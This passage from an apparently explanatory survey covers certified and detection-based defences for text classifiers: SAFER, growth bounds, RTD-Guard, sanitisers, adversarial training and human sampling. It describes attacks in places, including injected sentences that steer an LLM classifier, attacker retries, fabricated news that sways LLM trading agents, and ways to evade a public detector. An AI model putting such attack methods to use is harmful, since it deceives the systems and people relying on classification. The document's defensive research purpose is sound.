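2. Give each word a larger pool, made up of words it can reach through a chain of synonyms. If there are more than 100, keep the closest 100.
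3. Replace every word in the text with a random word from its pool and classify the result. Do this 5,000 times.
4. Choose the label with the most votes.

When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, most of the pool stays the same, so most of the random versions do too. Let q_i be the smallest share of its pool that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. In a text of n words, no attack can change a label's share of the vote by more than

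q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

The attacker could lower the right label's share by q and raise the runner-up's by q. The text is therefore certified if

(right label's share) − (runner-up's share) − 2q > 0

Suppose the classifier labels 96% of the versions "positive" and 4% "negative", a lead of 0.92. If five words each have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest have full overlap, q is about 0.23, and the lead is still 0.47 after subtracting 2q. With 20 such words, q rises to 0.64 and the proof fails, even though there may be no successful attack. Words in a group of 100 or fewer all have the same pool, so they overlap fully and swapping one for another does not affect the vote.

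The formula for q is exact, but the certificate is statistical because the 5,000 versions are only a sample. To allow for sampling error, the method subtracts about 0.05 more from the lead when there are two labels. It can still wrongly certify a text up to 1% of the time.

On whole film reviews, SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, reached a certified accuracy of 87.4% with BERT. An ordinary BERT model classified 91% of reviews correctly without an attack and 20.1% under TextFooler. With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.2%, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for the two interval methods. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, it certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the interval methods.

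A larger pool makes the votes steadier but the random versions less faithful to the text. Raising the maximum pool size from 100 words to 1,000 reduced the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy on film reviews from 88.1% to 67.5%. Classifying so many versions is also expensive. Valdes Gonzalez calculated that classifying a million film reviews with an encoder costs $12 to $33, so classifying 5,000 versions of each would cost $60,000 to $165,000.

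### What the proof leaves out

A certificate covers only the listed synonyms, so it does not apply to an unlisted synonym, a misspelling, a deleted word or an added sentence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and leave words outside the list to later work.

Words that should not be on the list cause the opposite problem. For example, "dinner" and "breakfast" still have very similar counter-fitted embeddings. If the list treats them as synonyms, a certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same when one replaces the other, even where the label should change.

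When a classifier is in use, the true label is unknown, so the certificate shows only that the predicted label is stable. If an attacker has altered a text using only listed synonyms, the original is one of the versions the certificate covers. The attack therefore cannot have changed the predicted label, though the classifier may have misclassified both texts.

### Growth bounds

A third approach limits how quickly the classifier's output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended their earlier growth-bound method, GBM, which limits the slope of the output. The new method, published in June 2026, also limits the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. If a substitution changes number j of the input by δ_j, output i changes by at most

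Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

M_ij is the steepest slope in the permitted range, and T_ijk is the greatest curvature. Training penalizes large values of both. The table gives results for a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics, tested against the attack that treats each text as a particle moving through the space of edits.

| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
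|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| Interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.8% |
| Slope only (GBM) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Slope and curvature (S-GBT) | 63.3% | 90.7% |

Bouri and colleagues describe the rise from 67.3% to 90.7% as a gain of 23.4% in certified robust accuracy. But these figures measure how often one attack failed, and another attack might succeed on the same texts. The formula doesn't prove an improvement either. Since M already contains the steepest slope in the whole range, the first sum is a valid limit on its own, and adding the second can only loosen it. Penalising curvature may still help in training.

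The comparison is also doubtful. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack as counting only texts that the model first classified correctly. Multiplying it by accuracy without an attack gives about 57% of all texts for S-GBT and 49% for GBM, a gain of eight points. But S-GBT scores higher under attack than without one in 10 of their 12 tests, and no other method ever does. This suggests that the older figures may already count all texts, in which case GBM's 67% is better than S-GBT's 57%.

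Bouri and colleagues worked out the bounds for convolutional networks and LSTMs, but not for BERT or LLMs. SAFER requires only a model's outputs, so it could in principle certify an LLM classifier, but this would take thousands of calls per text.

### Detecting replaced words

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to identify attacked texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used ELECTRA, a public language model from Google, for this purpose. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaces about 15% of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network learns to spot them. Word-substitution attacks leave similar traces, so Zhu and colleagues used the second network without further training:

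1. ELECTRA gives every token a probability that something has replaced it.
2. The detector blanks out the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier labels both the received text and the version with blanks.
4. The detector flags the text if the probability of the label first chosen changes by more than 0.3.

In one example, a classifier labelled a news item about email fraud as science and technology with 97% probability. After an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", the classifier labelled it as world news with 54% probability. Blanking out the suspicious tokens changed the label back to science and technology, with 96% probability. This reduced the probability of world news from 54% to at most 4%, a drop of at least 50 percentage points, which is well over the threshold.

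The detector looks for words that seem out of place rather than those that most affect the classifier's output, because blanking out the most important words would also change the output on many unedited texts. The oddest words in an unedited text are usually names and rare terms, and blanking them out often leaves the output unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tested BERT classifiers on three datasets, with four word-replacement attacks on each. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of unedited texts, the detector RTD-Guard caught 96.3% to 100% of the attacked texts, while a detector based on perplexity caught 14% to 70%. RTD-Guard caught at least 98% of edits from BAE, which chooses words that fit their context, so it can detect more than awkward synonyms.

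Checking 2,444 news items with RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds to classify them without a check. At that rate, checking a million would take about four hours. RTD-Guard also needs the classifier's probabilities, which many LLM services don't provide, and a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text. The tests did not cover added sentences or an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could run the public model on each edited text and keep only the edits it misses.

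### The false-alarm problem

When attacks are rare, a detector can catch most of them and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million texts have been attacked, and a detector catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 5% of the other texts. It would flag 900 attacked texts and 49,950 others.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked texts | 1,000 | 900 |
| Other texts | 999,000 | 49,950 |
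| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,850 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged texts, or 1.8%, are attacks. Reading them all at a minute each would take about 850 hours and would still miss the 100 attacks that were not flagged.

In general, if a share a of texts are attacked, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share u of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × u)

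This explains why laboratory results can look so much better. If a detector catches 98% of attacks with 10% false alarms, about 91% of its flags are correct when half the texts are attacked, but only 1% are when one text in 1,000 is attacked. For half the flags in the table to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%. If the rate stayed at 5% but 100,000 of the million texts were attacked, two-thirds of the flags would be correct.

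A false alarm is less of a burden if another program, rather than a person, checks the flagged text. For example, an operator could run SAFER, with its 5,000 votes per text, on only the 50,850 flagged texts, which would take about 5% of the computing needed for all one million.

### Defences against injected sentences

ELECTRA flags individual words that don't fit, but every word in an injected sentence can fit. Khan and P tested other defences on Laya, the public classifier that often predicted whichever label an injected sentence named. They designed each defence using some kinds of attack, then tested whether it also worked against kinds they had held out.

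A sanitiser edits the text before the classifier reads it. The one tested removed invisible spaces, replaced look-alike letters and deleted sentences containing typical injection phrases. On the fine-tuned Laya model, it cut the success rate of the sentence attacks used to build it from 22.9% to 6.5%, a reduction of 72%. It cut the success rate of new sentence attacks only from 36.8% to 27.0%, a reduction of 27%. The sanitiser did not change the model's accuracy on ordinary texts.

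A broader sanitiser, written by researchers who knew which attacks it would face, cut new sentence attacks to 15.5% and new character tricks from 34.9% to 1.5%. A sanitiser's success therefore depends largely on how well its author predicts the attacks.

Adversarial training worked better against injected sentences. Khan and P trained Laya on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 attacked ones. They trained a comparison model on the ordinary examples alone, repeating 761 of them in place of the attacked ones. New sentence attacks succeeded on 33% of texts for the comparison model and 3% for the model trained on attacks. The combined success rate of new character tricks and added boilerplate fell only from 25% to 20%. The model trained on attacks was 1.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary texts, a difference that could be due to chance.

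Training on instructions alone, or on bare mentions of a label alone, reduced the success of new sentence attacks by about as much as training on every kind of attack. The model had apparently learned to discount added sentences that name a label, whatever their form. This result is more encouraging than Jia and Liang's retraining on distractors, which failed once the distractor was moved. But the model could make mistakes when a genuine sentence names the right label, such as a customer's statement that a request is urgent.

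Khan and P also tried renaming the options A, B and C, so that a label's name in the text no longer matched any of them. This cut new sentence attacks from 36.8% to 26.0%, but made the model more likely to choose a false option that an attacker had added to the list.

The next table shows how these defences perform when an attacker can try several prepared edits on each text and keep the best.

| Defence | One edit | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 34 |
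|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no added defence | 23% | 54% | 65% | 87% |
| First sanitiser | 18% | 49% | 60% | 84% |
| Renamed options | 21% | 50% | 65% | 93% |
| Training on attacks | 5% | 15% | 26% | 58% |
| Training on attacks and broader sanitiser | 3% | 10% | 15% | 35% |

The first sanitiser offers almost no protection against an attacker with 34 tries. Training on attacks still helps, but the extra tries raise the attacker's success rate from 5% to 58%. About a quarter of the 34 edits change the options or their descriptions. An attacker who writes only the document normally cannot make those edits and would succeed less often. The attacker also needs to see which edit worked, so hiding the classifier's answers or limiting repeated submissions would make training on attacks much more useful.

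Another defence deletes every label's name from the text and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Khan and P tested it on an unfamiliar list of labels and on other languages, using a threshold meant to produce 5% false alarms. It caught 67% of new attacks but flagged 8% of ordinary texts. It was no better than chance at detecting character tricks. An operator would need to set the threshold again for each new kind of text.

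### Proof of origin and second sources

A false but plausible report contains nothing for a sanitiser to remove, and a better classifier would still classify it as if it were true. The operator therefore needs information from outside the text to tell that it is false.

A digital signature can establish a document's origin. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing "approved" to "rejected" makes the check fail, so a signature would expose the altered bank letter from the earlier example. It would not help against a spammer or job applicant who writes a false statement and signs it.

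A message from a trusted source can also be false if someone has taken over that source. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. Checking that the account was genuine would not have exposed the report as false, but calling the White House would have.

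A second source helps only if it is independent, so two websites that copy the same post count as one piece of evidence. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a single fabricated item that imitated agreement among several sources changed 53% of GPT-4o-mini's trading decisions and 40% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o-mini still acted on the false report every time when the researchers surrounded it with up to 240 ordinary headlines from the same news feed, though none of these contradicted it.

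Adding more models that read the same feed gave mixed results. The attacks changed about 10% of decisions when several analyst models reported to one trading model, but 84% when the models debated. Neither arrangement verified the report. Wang and Saxena recommend checking claims across separate feeds but did not test this defence. Checking takes time that a trader may not have, and a genuine scoop has only one source at first. An operator can require a second source for the most important decisions and let the program act alone on the rest.

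### Reading a sample

People cannot read a million texts, but they can read a random sample. If a share a of the texts are attacked, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^n

If 10% of texts are attacked, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one attacked text. If one in 1,000 is attacked, the sample must contain about 3,000 texts for the same chance. In either case, the reader still has to recognise the attacked text. Sampling is therefore a good defence against an attack large enough to change a total, but a poor one against an attack on a few important documents.

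In the earlier example, an attacker lowered the reported share of negative reviews among 10,000 from 60% to 50%. If 720 of the 1,000 reviews that changed label still read as negative to people, the true share is 57.2%. Readers who labelled 1,000 reviews chosen at random would usually get within three percentage points of that figure, which is close enough to show that the reported 50% is wrong. The operator could then publish the readers' estimate, but the other 9,000 labels would remain uncorrected, which matters if a program acts on each one.

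The sample for human review should include texts on which the classifier is confident, because Laya was often very confident in its wrong answers after an attack. The sample can focus on texts given the label an attacker would want, such as messages that a spam filter has let through. Texts within that group should be chosen at random so that an attacker cannot predict which ones someone will read.

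Readers can't detect a well-made falsification from the text alone, but they can check a sample against an outside source. A company that receives a million bank letters cannot ask the bank about every one. If 1% are false, asking about 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.
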